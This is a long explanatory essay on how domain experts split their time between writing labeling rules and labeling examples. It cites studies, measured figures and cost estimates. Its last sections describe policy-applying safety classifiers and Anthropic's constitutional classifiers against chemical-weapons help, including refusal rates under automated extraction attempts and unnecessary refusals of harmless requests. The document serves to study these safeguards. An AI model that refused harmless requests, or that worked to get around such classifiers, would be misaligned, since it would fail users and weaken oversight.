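The number of checks needed to put a limit on a rule's error rate doesn't depend on how many examples the rule labels, which favors rules in large collections. An hour of checking gives the same assurance about the error rate for 5,000 labels as for 5 million, but a 5% error rate means 250 wrong labels in the first case and 250,000 in the second. To keep the limit at 250 wrong labels while the number of labels grew tenfold, the expert would need about ten times as many checks.

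Good rules often fail this test. A rule with a 1% error rate has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 checks without a mistake. If the expert decides in advance to allow one mistake, she needs 93 checks for the same confidence, but the rule's chance of passing rises to 76%.

Many useful rules are nowhere near 95% precision. If a rule is right 80% of the time, the expert will find her first mistake after about five checks on average, and she then needs to know how bad the rule is. The margin of error for a precision of a is about

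1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For a rule with about 80% precision, reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 246 checks, or four hours. The value of the rule's labels is still uncertain, because by the earlier (2a − 1)² formula each label is worth 0.25 clean labels at 75% precision and 0.49 at 85%.

Rejecting bad rules takes much less expert time than measuring the precision of good ones. Suppose the expert checks 20 labels from each rule and keeps the rule if at least 16 are right. A rule with 90% precision would pass 96% of the time, and one with 60% precision would pass only 5% of the time. The outcome would be less predictable for rules in between, with an 80% rule passing 63% of the time.

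### The bill for twenty rules

The specialist with 100,000 documents takes 10 hours to write twenty rules. Checking 59 labels from each rule takes her nearly 20 more hours, about twice as long as writing them. The checking also gives her up to 1,180 clean labels, which is close to the crossover point for some tasks.

If she had spent all 30 hours labeling, she would have about 1,780 clean labels, 600 more than she has with the rules. Each rule set that Zhang and colleagues tested replaced only roughly 150 to 250 labels at the points compared earlier. By that standard, she would have been better off labeling than writing rules.

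The comparison changes if labels are slow to produce. If each label takes ten minutes, an expert could produce only 60 labels in the 10 hours she spends writing rules, so the rules could easily be worth that time. But checking all the rules would take nearly 200 hours.

Checking could also take longer. The 95% confidence applies to each rule separately, and if all twenty rules had a 5% error rate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one passing. To be 95% confident about all twenty at once, the specialist would need 117 checks per rule, or 39 hours in total. If she edits a rule, she also needs a new sample, because the edited rule will do well on the examples she used to fix it.

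Rare groups need their own checks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the 3/n limit also works within subgroups, such as patients of one age or gender, where n counts only the people in that subgroup. Suppose 1% of the notes that a rule labels are about children, and the rule is wrong about all of them. A random sample of 59 notes would include no children 55% of the time. A random sample would need about 5,900 notes to include 59 about children.

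If the notes record the patient's age, a computer can pick out the 59 notes directly. The specialist could do the same for a hospital with an unusual report format, but not for a group she hasn't thought of.

### Sharing checks between rules

Checking each rule separately takes too much expert time for companies with thousands of rules. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Chimera, a system Walmart used to sort products into more than 5,000 types. It combined trained classifiers with rules, such as one that assigns any product with "ring" in its title to the type "rings". An analyst could write 30 to 50 simple rules a day, and by March 2014 Chimera had 20,459 rules. Checking 59 labels from each rule would mean checking about 1.2 million labels, more than the 852,000 labeled products in Chimera's training data.

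The specialist can label a single random sample and use it to test every rule. This takes no more of the specialist's time than labeling a separate sample for each rule. A random sample of 1,180 documents contains, on average, 59 matches for each rule that covers 5% of the collection. It also includes documents on which every rule abstains, so the specialist can see what the rules miss.

A shared sample works badly for rules that cover few examples, which Suganthan G.C. and colleagues call "tail" rules. Their example is a rule that assigns products with "Christmas tree" in the title to holiday decorations, at a store that sells only a few such products. If a rule covers one document in a thousand, the specialist's 1,180 documents would contain about one match.

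Another approach is to start with examples that several rules label, since one clean label then tests all of those rules. In Snorkel's chemical–disease task, 33 rules gave an average of 1.8 votes per pair. Checking a separate sample of 59 pairs for each rule would take 1,947 checks, and sharing pairs between rules could reduce that to about 1,100 at best. This doesn't help much with tail rules either, because they rarely overlap with others.

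The fastest option is to check only the combined labels. The specialist could make the 59 checks in an hour, whereas checking the rules separately would take 20 hours. Checking the combined labels also catches mistakes that all the rules agree on, provided they are common enough to appear in the sample. But it measures only average accuracy, so a rule with low coverage could be wrong every time without her noticing.

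Walmart used this method to check Chimera's product classifications. Crowd workers judged a sample from each batch, and the batch went ahead only if its estimated precision was at least 92%. Analysts examined the products the crowd had flagged, then wrote new rules or corrected labels. Precision stayed at 92% to 93% over more than 16 million products, so about one classification in thirteen was wrong.

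Walmart also used a program to generate 100,000 rules from labeled products. Crowd workers and analysts estimated that the 63,000 most promising rules had a combined precision of 95%, and the other 37,000 had a combined precision of 92%. Walmart added both sets, which reduced the number of products that Chimera declined to classify by 18%. Hundreds of the 37,000 rules could have been wrong every time without pulling the average below 92%. The analysts later removed inaccurate rules when they had time.

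Chimera needed repeated checks because products and their descriptions kept changing. For example, when Walmart split "pants" into "work pants" and "jeans", the old rules for pants no longer applied. A hospital that keeps adding notes to its training set would also have to repeat its checks, and it couldn't use crowd workers for them if judging the notes requires a physician.

### Looking where mistakes are likely

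An expert can find more mistakes per hour by checking examples on which rules disagree. Suppose two independent rules for a yes-or-no question are each right 80% of the time. They disagree on 32% of the examples that both label, and one of them must be wrong each time. Checking 30 of these disagreements would reveal 30 mistakes, while checking 30 random examples that both rules label would reveal about 12. Each check of a disagreement also gives a clean label that contradicts one of the rules, and such labels tend to be more useful for training.

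These checks can't measure the rules' precision, because each rule is wrong on about half of the disagreements. They also miss the 4% of examples that both rules get wrong. If the rules are near copies, such as several phrase searches that all ignore negation, they share almost all their mistakes.

Disagreement also requires at least two votes on an example. In the genomics task with 146 rules, only about 27% of the examples received more than one vote, so an expert who checked only disagreements would never see most of the collection. She could set aside 59 checks for examples with only one vote or with votes that all agree. If she found no mistakes, she could be 95% confident that the error rate among all such examples was below 5%.

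Suganthan G.C. and colleagues suggest checking the rules that apply to the most items first. Suppose four of the specialist's rules label 15,000 documents each and the other sixteen label 2,500 each. Checking only those four takes 236 checks, or about four hours, and covers 60% of the labels. A mistake in any one of the other sixteen can produce at most 2,500 wrong labels.

Dividing expert checks among rules by coverage works poorly if the rare examples are the important ones. In the terms-of-service task, a rule that labels ordinary sentences "fair" would get most of the checks, although the rules that find unfair terms probably matter more to a lawyer and cover few sentences.

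A rule that applies to only a few items can also come to apply to many. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues propose tracking this number for each rule and alerting an analyst when an unchecked rule becomes important. Analysts could then put off checking the Christmas-tree rule until a new vendor sends in thousands of trees.

### Using the checks to weight the rules

The clean labels experts produce while checking rules can also improve the label model, which can then use them to measure each rule's accuracy instead of estimating it from the rules' votes.

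Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, calculated how many clean labels it takes to replace a given number of unlabeled examples for this purpose. In their theory, every rule votes on every example, and each rule depends on at most one other. With m rules and n clean labels, the excess error of the combined labels is at most about

m/(2n) + B.

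B is the error from combining the votes as if the rules were independent. The first term shrinks toward zero as the expert adds clean labels.

Without clean labels, the bound has a similar term that shrinks with more unlabeled examples, and it also includes B. But if the label model ignores dependencies between rules, the bound has another term that does not shrink with more unlabeled examples. This term is proportional to d/m, where d is the number of pairs of rules whose dependencies the model ignores.

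If the rules are independent, a clean label is worth a fixed number of unlabeled examples, fewer than five in simulations. If they aren't, a clean label is worth more as the unlabeled collection grows, because extra unlabeled examples stop helping. Suppose there are 20 rules and the ignored dependencies add 0.05 to the error. Since 20/(2 × 200) = 0.05, about 200 clean labels would match any number of unlabeled examples. This estimate is rough because it compares upper limits on the errors.

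Clean labels don't remove B. In the earlier example of three copied rules, clean labels would correct the label model's estimate of each copy's accuracy, but the model would still count the same evidence three times.

Chen and colleagues also found a partial remedy that requires no clean labels. The usual method estimates a rule's accuracy by comparing it with two others chosen at random. Their version takes the median of the estimates from every possible pair, because pairs that include a dependent rule tend to give extreme estimates. With 20 rules, each rule gets 171 estimates. If there are more than five rules and enough unlabeled data, the median removes the error in the estimated accuracies as long as fewer than (m − 1)(m − 2)/4 pairs are dependent, where m is the number of rules.

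They tested both approaches on film reviews, using rules based on positive and negative words. With 40,000 unlabeled reviews, the combined labels had an F1 score of 64.8 with the usual method and 68.1 with the median. Clean labels for all 40,000 raised the score to 71.8. The table shows how much of that gain a few clean labels could provide.

| Clean labels | F1, clean labels alone | F1, with 40,000 unlabeled reviews and the median |
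|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

Forty clean labels were about as useful as 40,000 unlabeled reviews under the usual method, and 120 labels did better than the median version. At a minute each, 120 labels would take two hours. This is only one task with simple rules, but it suggests an expert can weight her rules with far fewer checks than she would need to verify each one.

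The expert can reuse the clean labels from her checks to train the end model, as Zhu and colleagues did, but she still needs a separate test set. If she chose which examples to check by looking for disagreements, the labeled set will contain too many difficult examples, and a model trained on it may learn the wrong class proportions.

### Checking during routine work

Some hospital laboratories have made checking part of a job that experts already do. They use ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert adds a rule whenever she sees the system get a case wrong. A pathologist reviewing a patient's test results might disagree with the system's comment on them. She then enters the right comment and selects the features of the results that justify it. If the resulting rule would also change a correct comment on an earlier case, the software prompts her to select another feature that distinguishes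 the two cases.

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that pathologists take a median of a minute or two to add a rule. They have already noticed what is wrong, so they only have to select the features. One system grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, which also works out to at most two minutes per rule.

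The method is widely used. Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells software for it, reports more than 800 sets of rules at over 90 sites, with about 16,000 rules in the largest set. Much of the evidence comes from the company and people connected with it, including the researcher Paul Compton, who owns a small share of the company.

The two minutes don't include the time spent reading cases. An early system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney added comments to about 100 laboratory reports a day for about four years, and a pathologist checked them. At 250 working days a year, that is about 100,000 checks, or 50 for each of the roughly 2,000 rules the system ended up with. The hospital needed somebody to review the comments anyway, so the checks added little to the expert time the rules required.

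Testing a new rule against earlier cases shows only whether it breaks a result that was already right. Someone has to keep reading new cases to find new mistakes. The company says its customers now issue more than 80% of their patient-specific reports without human validation, so a pathologist may never see a mistake in one of those reports.

A specialist labeling training data usually has no routine work of this kind to rely on. If her rules are wrong on one document in five, she has to read for about five minutes to find a mistake that takes two minutes to fix. Once they are wrong on only one in fifty, she has to read for 50 minutes before she can write the next rule, which still takes two minutes.

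## When should an expert write rules, label examples or do both?

An expert can write good rules only if she can explain how she reaches her judgments. Builders of expert systems, programs that give advice by applying specialists' rules, already faced this problem. A computer specialist would interview the expert and turn her answers into rules. According to Metfessel and O'Rorke (1990), in *An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications*, these interviews could take months, partly because the two lacked a common vocabulary. Much of an expert's knowledge is also tacit, meaning she can use it but can't put it into words. Researchers called the difficulty of turning expertise into rules the knowledge engineering bottleneck.

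With machine learning, experts could skip the interviews and diagnose a few hundred cases instead, and a program could look for rules that fit their diagnoses.

### Experts' rules for soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky compared the two approaches in 1980 on 17 soybean diseases. Metfessel and O'Rorke report that the rules a program learned from diagnosed cases were right 98% of the time, while a system built from experts' rules was right 72% of the time.

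A fuller account followed in 1983 from Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. They described each plant by up to 41 features, such as the month, the rainfall and whether the leaves had spots. Plant pathologists explained how they diagnose each disease, and the researchers turned the explanations into scoring rules. For powdery mildew, 80% of the score came from three main signs: the disease appeared in August or September, the leaves were abnormal, and mildew grew on their upper surface. The other 20% came from dry weather and a normal or high temperature. A plant with all three main signs and one of the two weather conditions scored

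0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The system chose the disease with the highest score and listed any others within 0.2 of it as alternatives.

The learning program received a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed, probably about 290. This estimate is based on the test cases: Michalski and colleagues tested both sets of rules on 340 cases, and the *Large Soybean Database* (1988) records a later study with 340 test cases and 290 training cases.

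| | Experts' stated rules | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The pathologists' rules narrowed 17 diseases to about three and nearly always kept the right one, so the pathologists could evidently say which signs matter. But the rules often ranked the remaining diseases wrongly. Some of these errors may come from the 80:20 split, which the researchers assumed themselves and used for every disease.

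Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the 1980 version of the learning program already contained knowledge from experts. The study therefore compared expert knowledge plus examples with expert knowledge alone, so it is better evidence for combining the two than for using labels alone.

### Students who couldn't describe their own grading

Ben-David and Mandel ran an experiment without that help. Business students each graded about 95 imaginary lecturers from 0 to 4, based on four ratings, including ones for teaching method and attitude toward students. The students then wrote if-then rules to reproduce their own grades. The researchers trained several models on 70% of each student's grades and compared the models with the student's rules on the other 30%.

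| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.32 |
| Linear regression | 0.53 |
| Student's own rules | 1.27 |

The neural network beat the rules for all 14 students in the comparison. On average, the students' rules also did worse than predicting the average grade for every lecturer, which would have given a squared error of about 0.98 because the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99.

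The rules also took most students more than an hour, compared with less than 20 minutes for the grading. Of the 39 students who did the grading, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction, and the results cover only those 14.

The students were not experienced decision-makers, and their first drafts were used without revision. A specialist using Snorkel can run a rule, look at its mistakes and revise it. An end model trained on the rules' labels might also have corrected some mistakes, but both this study and the soybean study used the rules' output as the final decision.

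The task was also hard to write rules for, because the students had to weigh four ratings against each other, whereas the cardiomegaly rule needs only one phrase. Experts can probably write down a judgment more easily when it rests on a few decisive signs than when it balances many weak ones. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that labeling was easiest for people who could recognize an unwanted comment but not define it.

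### Asking about words instead of documents

An expert who can't write a complete rule may still recognize a word that suggests a particular label. Several researchers have built systems in which people look at single words or other features of a text and choose the label each one indicates.

In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) found that people took a fifth as long to judge a word as to label a document. People identified more than half of the words most useful for classification. They could miss a word whose meaning they didn't know, such as "ct", which stands for "cents" and is a strong sign that a news article is about company earnings. Reading a few articles might have taught them this, which is one reason to ask about documents and words together.

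The advantage depends on how long the documents are. In *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, Druck, Settles and McCallum timed people marking the parts of apartment advertisements, such as the rent and the contact details. People took 0.7 seconds to label each word in an advertisement, compared with 4 seconds to say what a word generally indicates, or 2 seconds to skip it. An advertisement has about 115 words, so in ten minutes a person could label about seven advertisements or give up to 150 general clues, such as that "call" indicates contact details.

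In simulations of ten minutes' work, the clues produced a model that labeled 74.6% of words correctly, while the best model trained on labeled advertisements reached 57.9%. The gap was smaller on bibliographic references, which take only about 24 seconds each to label: 88.2% with clues and 83.2% with labels. Three real users tried both methods for ten minutes, and all got better results with clues.

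Druck and colleagues used each clue to set a target for the model's average prediction across all the places where the clue matched. If a user said that "call" indicates contact details, training pushed the average prediction for "call" toward that label. If a word such as "included" could indicate either utilities or other features of the apartment, the target was an even split between the two. The model could then use the surrounding words to decide each case. When the researchers instead used clues to label each match directly, choosing at random if a clue had two meanings, accuracy fell to 60.8% on the advertisements and 66.2% on the references. An expert's clue may therefore be more useful as a statement about the average than as a label for every match.

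Labeling words works better for some criteria than for others. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes a tool for labeling both documents and words. Its classifier counts how often each word appears in each class, and labeling a word adds 50 imaginary appearances to its count for that class. With ten labeled words per class and no labeled documents, the classifier was 96.9% accurate at telling baseball posts from hockey posts, but only 72.0% accurate at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, where guessing would give 50%. A program with access to all the true labels chose the words, so a person might do worse.

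An expert can also run out of useful words to label. In another simulation, Settles found that 90 additional labeled words raised accuracy much more than 100 labeled documents on three of four collections. On the fourth, a set of Reuters news articles, the extra words lowered accuracy. The simulated user had to label 100 words even after the useful ones were gone, and marked "proven" as a sign of articles about gold. Settles expected real people to label the words they were sure of and then switch to documents.

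### Letting a program propose the rules

An expert can also judge complete rules without writing them. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, developed a system called INTERVAL that alternates between asking for labels and asking about rules:

1. The system trains an end model on the labels and rules it has so far.
2. It groups similar unlabeled documents and picks one from a group about which the model is uncertain.
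3. The expert labels that document.
4. The system searches for rules that give the document the same label, match at least 100 unlabeled documents, and are at least 75% precise on the documents already labeled.
5. The expert accepts or rejects the most precise of these rules, and the cycle starts again.

In one example, the expert labels a news report about India's prime minister as "world news". The system proposes a rule that any article containing "prime minister" is world news, and the expert accepts it. She rejects a similar rule for "international" because that word also appears in business articles.

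Some rules use a language model to find patterns that don't depend on exact wording. The system gives the model a restaurant review followed by "Overall, the experience is" and a blank. If "terrible" is among the model's ten most likely words for the blank, the rule labels the review negative, even if the word never appears in the review.

Karamanolakis and colleagues tested INTERVAL on six datasets, starting with 20 labels per class. A query was either one label or one judgment on a rule, and INTERVAL divided its queries evenly between the two. The table shows the average F1 score.

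| Queries | Labels only | Labels and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 73.9 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 76.1 | 82.8 |
| 250 | 79.9 | 86.2 |

The starting labels alone gave a score of 68.0, and labeling the whole training set gave 88.0. A version of INTERVAL that asked only about rules scored 78.2, so both kinds of question helped. Asking about more than one rule per document made little difference. After 100 queries, the score was 82.8 with up to one rule per document, 83.0 with up to two, and 82.1 with up to five.

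However, the program's own rules account for part of the improvement. A model trained with the starting labels and automatically generated rules that no expert had judged scored 77.5, higher than the model trained with 100 extra labels. The fairest test of the expert's judgments would include a model trained with both 100 extra labels and the unjudged rules, but Karamanolakis and colleagues don't report that combination.

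Rules that people had written earlier scored 76.8 on average, about the same as 100 extra labels, but the comparison varied by dataset. Five rules for film reviews beat 100 labels, so each rule was worth more than 20 labels. For question types, 68 rules did worse than 100 labels, so each rule was worth less than 1.5 labels. The number of rules is a poor measure of how long they took to write, because a single rule can contain a long list of words.

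### What a judgment on a rule is worth

Judging a rule usually takes longer than labeling an example. To allow for this, Karamanolakis and colleagues fixed the budget at the time needed for 100 labels and increased the assumed time per rule judgment until INTERVAL did no better than labeling alone. On average across the six datasets, that happened when judging a rule took 5.2 times as long as labeling an example. The paper's claim of up to nine times comes from one dataset, Yelp reviews.

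| Dataset | Highest worthwhile price of a rule judgment, in labels | What the budget buys at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9 | 10 labels and 10 judgments |
| Film reviews | 8 | 11 of each |
| YouTube spam, SMS spam, news topics | 4 | 20 of each |
| Question types | 2 | 33 of each |

On Yelp reviews, ten labels plus ten judgments of suggested rules were as useful as 100 labels, so each judgment replaced nine labels. For question types, each judgment replaced two labels. Every suggested rule labeled at least 100 documents, so the number of documents a rule labels greatly overstates how many it saves the expert from labeling.

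The main weakness of the experiment is that no expert took part. A program simulated the expert by checking each rule against hidden true labels, and accepted the rule if it was right on a large enough share of all the documents it matched. A person would have to read at least 100 documents to know as much. Karamanolakis and colleagues say a test with real experts would be too expensive.

A real expert could judge some rules in a few seconds from their wording, but wording can mislead, as the cardiomegaly rule shows. If she reads 20 matches before deciding, judging the rule takes as much effort as labeling 20 examples, which is more than the highest figure in the table. The end model can train on those 20 labels, but the examples are less varied than a random sample.

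### Precision or coverage

An expert who edits a rule often has to choose between making it more precise and letting it match more examples. Karamanolakis and colleagues studied this choice by training end models on random subsets of existing expert rules, with more than 1,000 combinations of rules and models per dataset. They then looked for the weight w that best predicted the end model's F1 score from

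precision^w × coverage^(1 − w).

A weight above 0.5 means that precision matters more. It was between 0.70 and 1.00 on five datasets and 0.54 on news topics.

These weights apply to proportional changes, so a large enough increase in coverage can still be worthwhile. With the YouTube spam weight of 0.8, raising precision from 70% to 90% increases the predicted score by 22%, and doubling coverage increases it by 15%. With the weight for news topics, the same improvement in precision adds 15%, and doubling coverage adds 38%. The earlier (2a − 1)² formula also favors precision, since a label from a 90% rule is worth four times as much as one from a 70% rule.

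The F1 score of a rule set did not predict the F1 score of the end model well. On YouTube spam, some rule sets scored below 0.2, but the end models trained with them scored above 0.8. A rule set that abstains on most examples has lower recall and therefore a lower F1 score, but the few labels it gives may be good enough for training. Karamanolakis and colleagues suggest focusing on precision once the rules cover more than half of the examples.

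### Keeping a rule close to its example

Writing rules from labeled examples also helps because each example shows what the expert had in mind. In *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (2020), Awasthi and colleagues attach each rule to the example that prompted it. During training, their method learns where each rule applies and can ignore its other matches. If an expert wrote the "enlarged heart" rule from a note about a patient with the condition, the method might learn not to apply it to notes that report no enlargement. This reduces coverage somewhat but improves precision.

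*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* instead uses the sentence that the expert explains as a test that each resulting rule must pass. This catches many misreadings of the explanation, but a single example can't show that a rule is too broad. The "enlarged heart" rule would label the sick patient's note correctly but mislabel every note in which a doctor rules out an enlarged heart.

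Some evidence suggests that real users benefit from both writing rules and labeling examples. *Experimental evaluation of integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition* reports that combining the two made expert systems more accurate and faster to develop. Users also found the combination less difficult than working without machine learning.

### Stronger models favor labels

INTERVAL's end models were weak by current standards, which probably made rules look more valuable. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on four of the same datasets, using 50 clean labels per class and no rules.

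| Task | INTERVAL, 100 queries (F1) | RoBERTa, 50 labels per class (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 78.8 | 88.0 |
| Film reviews | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.2 | 95.0 |
| Types of question | 66.6 | 93.0 |

The two columns use different measures, but that difference can't explain gaps this large. The numbers of clean labels were similar. On the film reviews, INTERVAL used 40 labels to start, another 40 to decide when to stop training, and about 50 from its queries, while RoBERTa used 100. A better pretrained model helped more than 50 judgments on rules did. The earlier comparison showed that adding rules to RoBERTa's 50 labels per class would have helped little, if at all.

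### How to spend the next hour

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for dividing an expert's time, but the evidence supports a reasonable order of work.

1. **Label a random sample first.** The expert spends about 20 minutes labeling and writes down her reason for each label. The project needs clean labels anyway, and the sample shows how long a label takes and how rare the important examples are.

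2. **See whether the reasons work as rules.** She turns the most common reason into a rule and runs it on new examples that she labels without seeing its output. If it often contradicts her, or if her reasons involve weighing many factors, she should go back to labeling. She may still be able to list telling words.

3. **Compare the rule with the labels it would replace.** Counting the rule's matches takes a computer seconds, and a rule with few matches is rarely worth more time. Otherwise, a rule is worth writing if

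   labels replaced × time per label > time to write and check the rule.

A rule that takes 15 minutes and replaces five labels, close to INTERVAL's average, saves time only if each label takes more than three minutes. If it replaces 20 labels, as the best written rules did, the threshold drops to 45 seconds. When checks of the rule also serve as training labels, the rule effectively takes less time.

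4. **Train the best available pretrained model on the labels so far.** If it already does better than the rules on clean labels, the next hour should go to labeling examples on which it is uncertain. Rules are more promising if the model handles the language or subject poorly, or if a random sample contains almost none of the examples that matter.

5. **Consider what happens if the rule is wrong in the same way every time.** If the rule's mistakes could all fall on one group of patients, the expert can use the rule to find notes and then label those notes herself. This keeps most of the rule's value as a search tool, and a mistake in the rule no longer becomes a wrong label. If errors are cheap and easy to reverse, the rule can label its matches directly after a short check.

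At the end of the hour, she can compare the model's score with and without the new rules, but the comparison is often inconclusive. With 100 clean labels and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error on each score is about 8 percentage points, which is more than most single rules will add. Until she has enough labels to measure the difference, she can alternate between one label and one rule, as INTERVAL does, so that she doesn't spend the whole hour on the less useful of the two.

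## What changes when a language model applies the expert's instructions?

Most of the rules described so far look for particular words. An expert can also write instructions as she would for a colleague and have a language model apply them. For the heart notes, she might write, "Answer yes if the note reports an enlarged heart. Answer no if it rules one out." The model reads the instructions together with each note and returns a label.

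OpenAI released two models for this kind of work in October 2025. The user supplies a written policy and a text, and the model returns a decision along with its reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). For example, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating. A conventional moderation classifier instead has to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it.

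| | Rule written as code | Policy applied by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only examples that match the condition | Every example, unless the policy lets the model abstain |
| Paraphrase | Misses wording the expert didn't list | Usually recognizes the same meaning in other words |
| Skill needed | Some programming, or a programmer's help | Clear writing |
| Cost per example | Almost nothing | A fee or computing time for each one |
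| Repeatability | Same label every time | Labels can change between runs or model versions |

The biggest advantage of a language model over keyword rules is probably that it can recognize the same meaning in different words. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yelp review complaining that a business no longer opens to the public, although its storefront still gives opening hours. The review is negative but contains no word like "terrible" or "rude", and none of the keyword rules from two automatic systems gave it a label. A language model that reads the whole review would probably recognize the complaint. This fits the experiment with YouTube comments, in which prompts caught far more unwanted comments than word lists did.

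Labeling every example can also do harm, because the language model may guess where a code rule would abstain. When Lam and colleagues let machine-written rules abstain on uncertain examples, the F1 score of the model trained on the labels rose from 78.2 to 87.0 on YouTube spam and by two or three points on two other tasks. An expert writing a policy can give the language model an "unsure" option for the same reason.

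The cost per example depends on the length of the prompt. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared the costs of sorting chatbots' refusals into categories. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4o cost about $10 per 1,000 items. A small trained classifier cost half a cent and agreed with the majority of human labelers about as often as the best language model (52.5% versus 52.1% of the time).

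At those prices, labeling 100,000 notes with GPT-4o would cost $1,000. An expert charging $400 an hour could label 150 notes for the same amount. A project pays this cost once to label a training set, but a platform that screens every message pays it continually. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

### When the model misreads the policy

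Suppose 2% of the 100,000 notes mention that the patient's father had an enlarged heart. The expert wrote two sentences and didn't specify whose heart counts. If the model answers "yes" for all of these notes, it produces 2,000 wrong labels.

The expert could add that only the patient's own heart counts, but the model might still misread notes that list the father's illness under a "Family history" heading without repeating the word "father". A computer runs code exactly as written, so a code rule fails only when the expert wrote the wrong condition. When a model applies a written policy, its labels can be wrong even if the instructions are right, and it may repeat the mistake on every note of that kind.

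Such a mistake is also harder to trace. An expert can find the line of code that produced a wrong label, but a policy has no equivalent line. The model's stated reasoning may help her find the cause, though OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

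Asking the same model five times is unlikely to help much, since all five answers would share the misreading. A different model, or a code rule that searches for "father" and "mother", is more likely to give a different answer, which would draw the expert's attention to the affected notes.

Once she knows about the problem, she can fix it with one sentence. But the model has to read all 100,000 notes again, which costs another $1,000, while rerunning an edited code rule costs almost nothing. The new sentence might also change labels on notes unrelated to family history. She can compare the old and new labels and read a sample of those that changed.

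### How closely do the labels match experts' labels?

OpenAI first developed its approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool on policy-labeling tasks by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. Policy-based labeling therefore still depends on expert labels, but the model can apply what it learned from those labels to policies the experts never saw.

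In OpenAI's hardest test, each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The table also shows F1 scores on two public datasets: a 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which contains people's messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Correct on all policies | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
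| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A model that scores 46.3% overall could still be much more accurate on each policy. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each test included, but if the errors were independent, the model would be right on each policy about 93% of the time with ten policies, or 86% with five. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

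Policy training raised the score on the hardest test by nearly 14 points but added less than three points on either public dataset. The training seems to help most when a model has to keep several sets of instructions separate. The 20b model did about as well as the 120b model on both public datasets.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies written instructions. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks, but gives no figures for the difference in performance. At a minute each, 20,000 labels would take an expert 333 hours, so an expert with only an afternoon couldn't provide them. Fewer labels may sometimes be enough, since Google's ad-safety project needed only a few hundred well-chosen ones from experts.

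OpenAI recommends policies mainly for risks that are new or changing, for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for cases with too few examples to train on. It also combines the two methods in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to it.

### From a written list to training data

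A language model can also use an expert's instructions to write new examples, which is useful when real ones are rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used this method to train classifiers that block help with chemical weapons. They started with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

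The list becomes training data in four steps:

1. A language model writes requests that span the categories on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused to do the task.
3. Models paraphrase and translate the remaining examples, which varies the wording without changing the meaning or the label.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and answers, including material from contractors, and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

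The model is told whether to write a permitted or a restricted text, so the label is set before the text exists, whereas labeling normally starts with an existing text. Nobody has to label the examples one by one, but if the model writes a harmless text when asked for a harmful one, the label is wrong. Every paraphrase and translation of that text then has the same wrong label.

Sharma and colleagues call the permitted half of the list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, since a classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. When the policy changes, they can edit the list, generate new data and retrain the classifier.

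In an automated test, a version of Claude with these classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The successor system performed better on both counts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That is 500 flags per million requests, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the earlier rate. Most of the people affected presumably had harmless questions.

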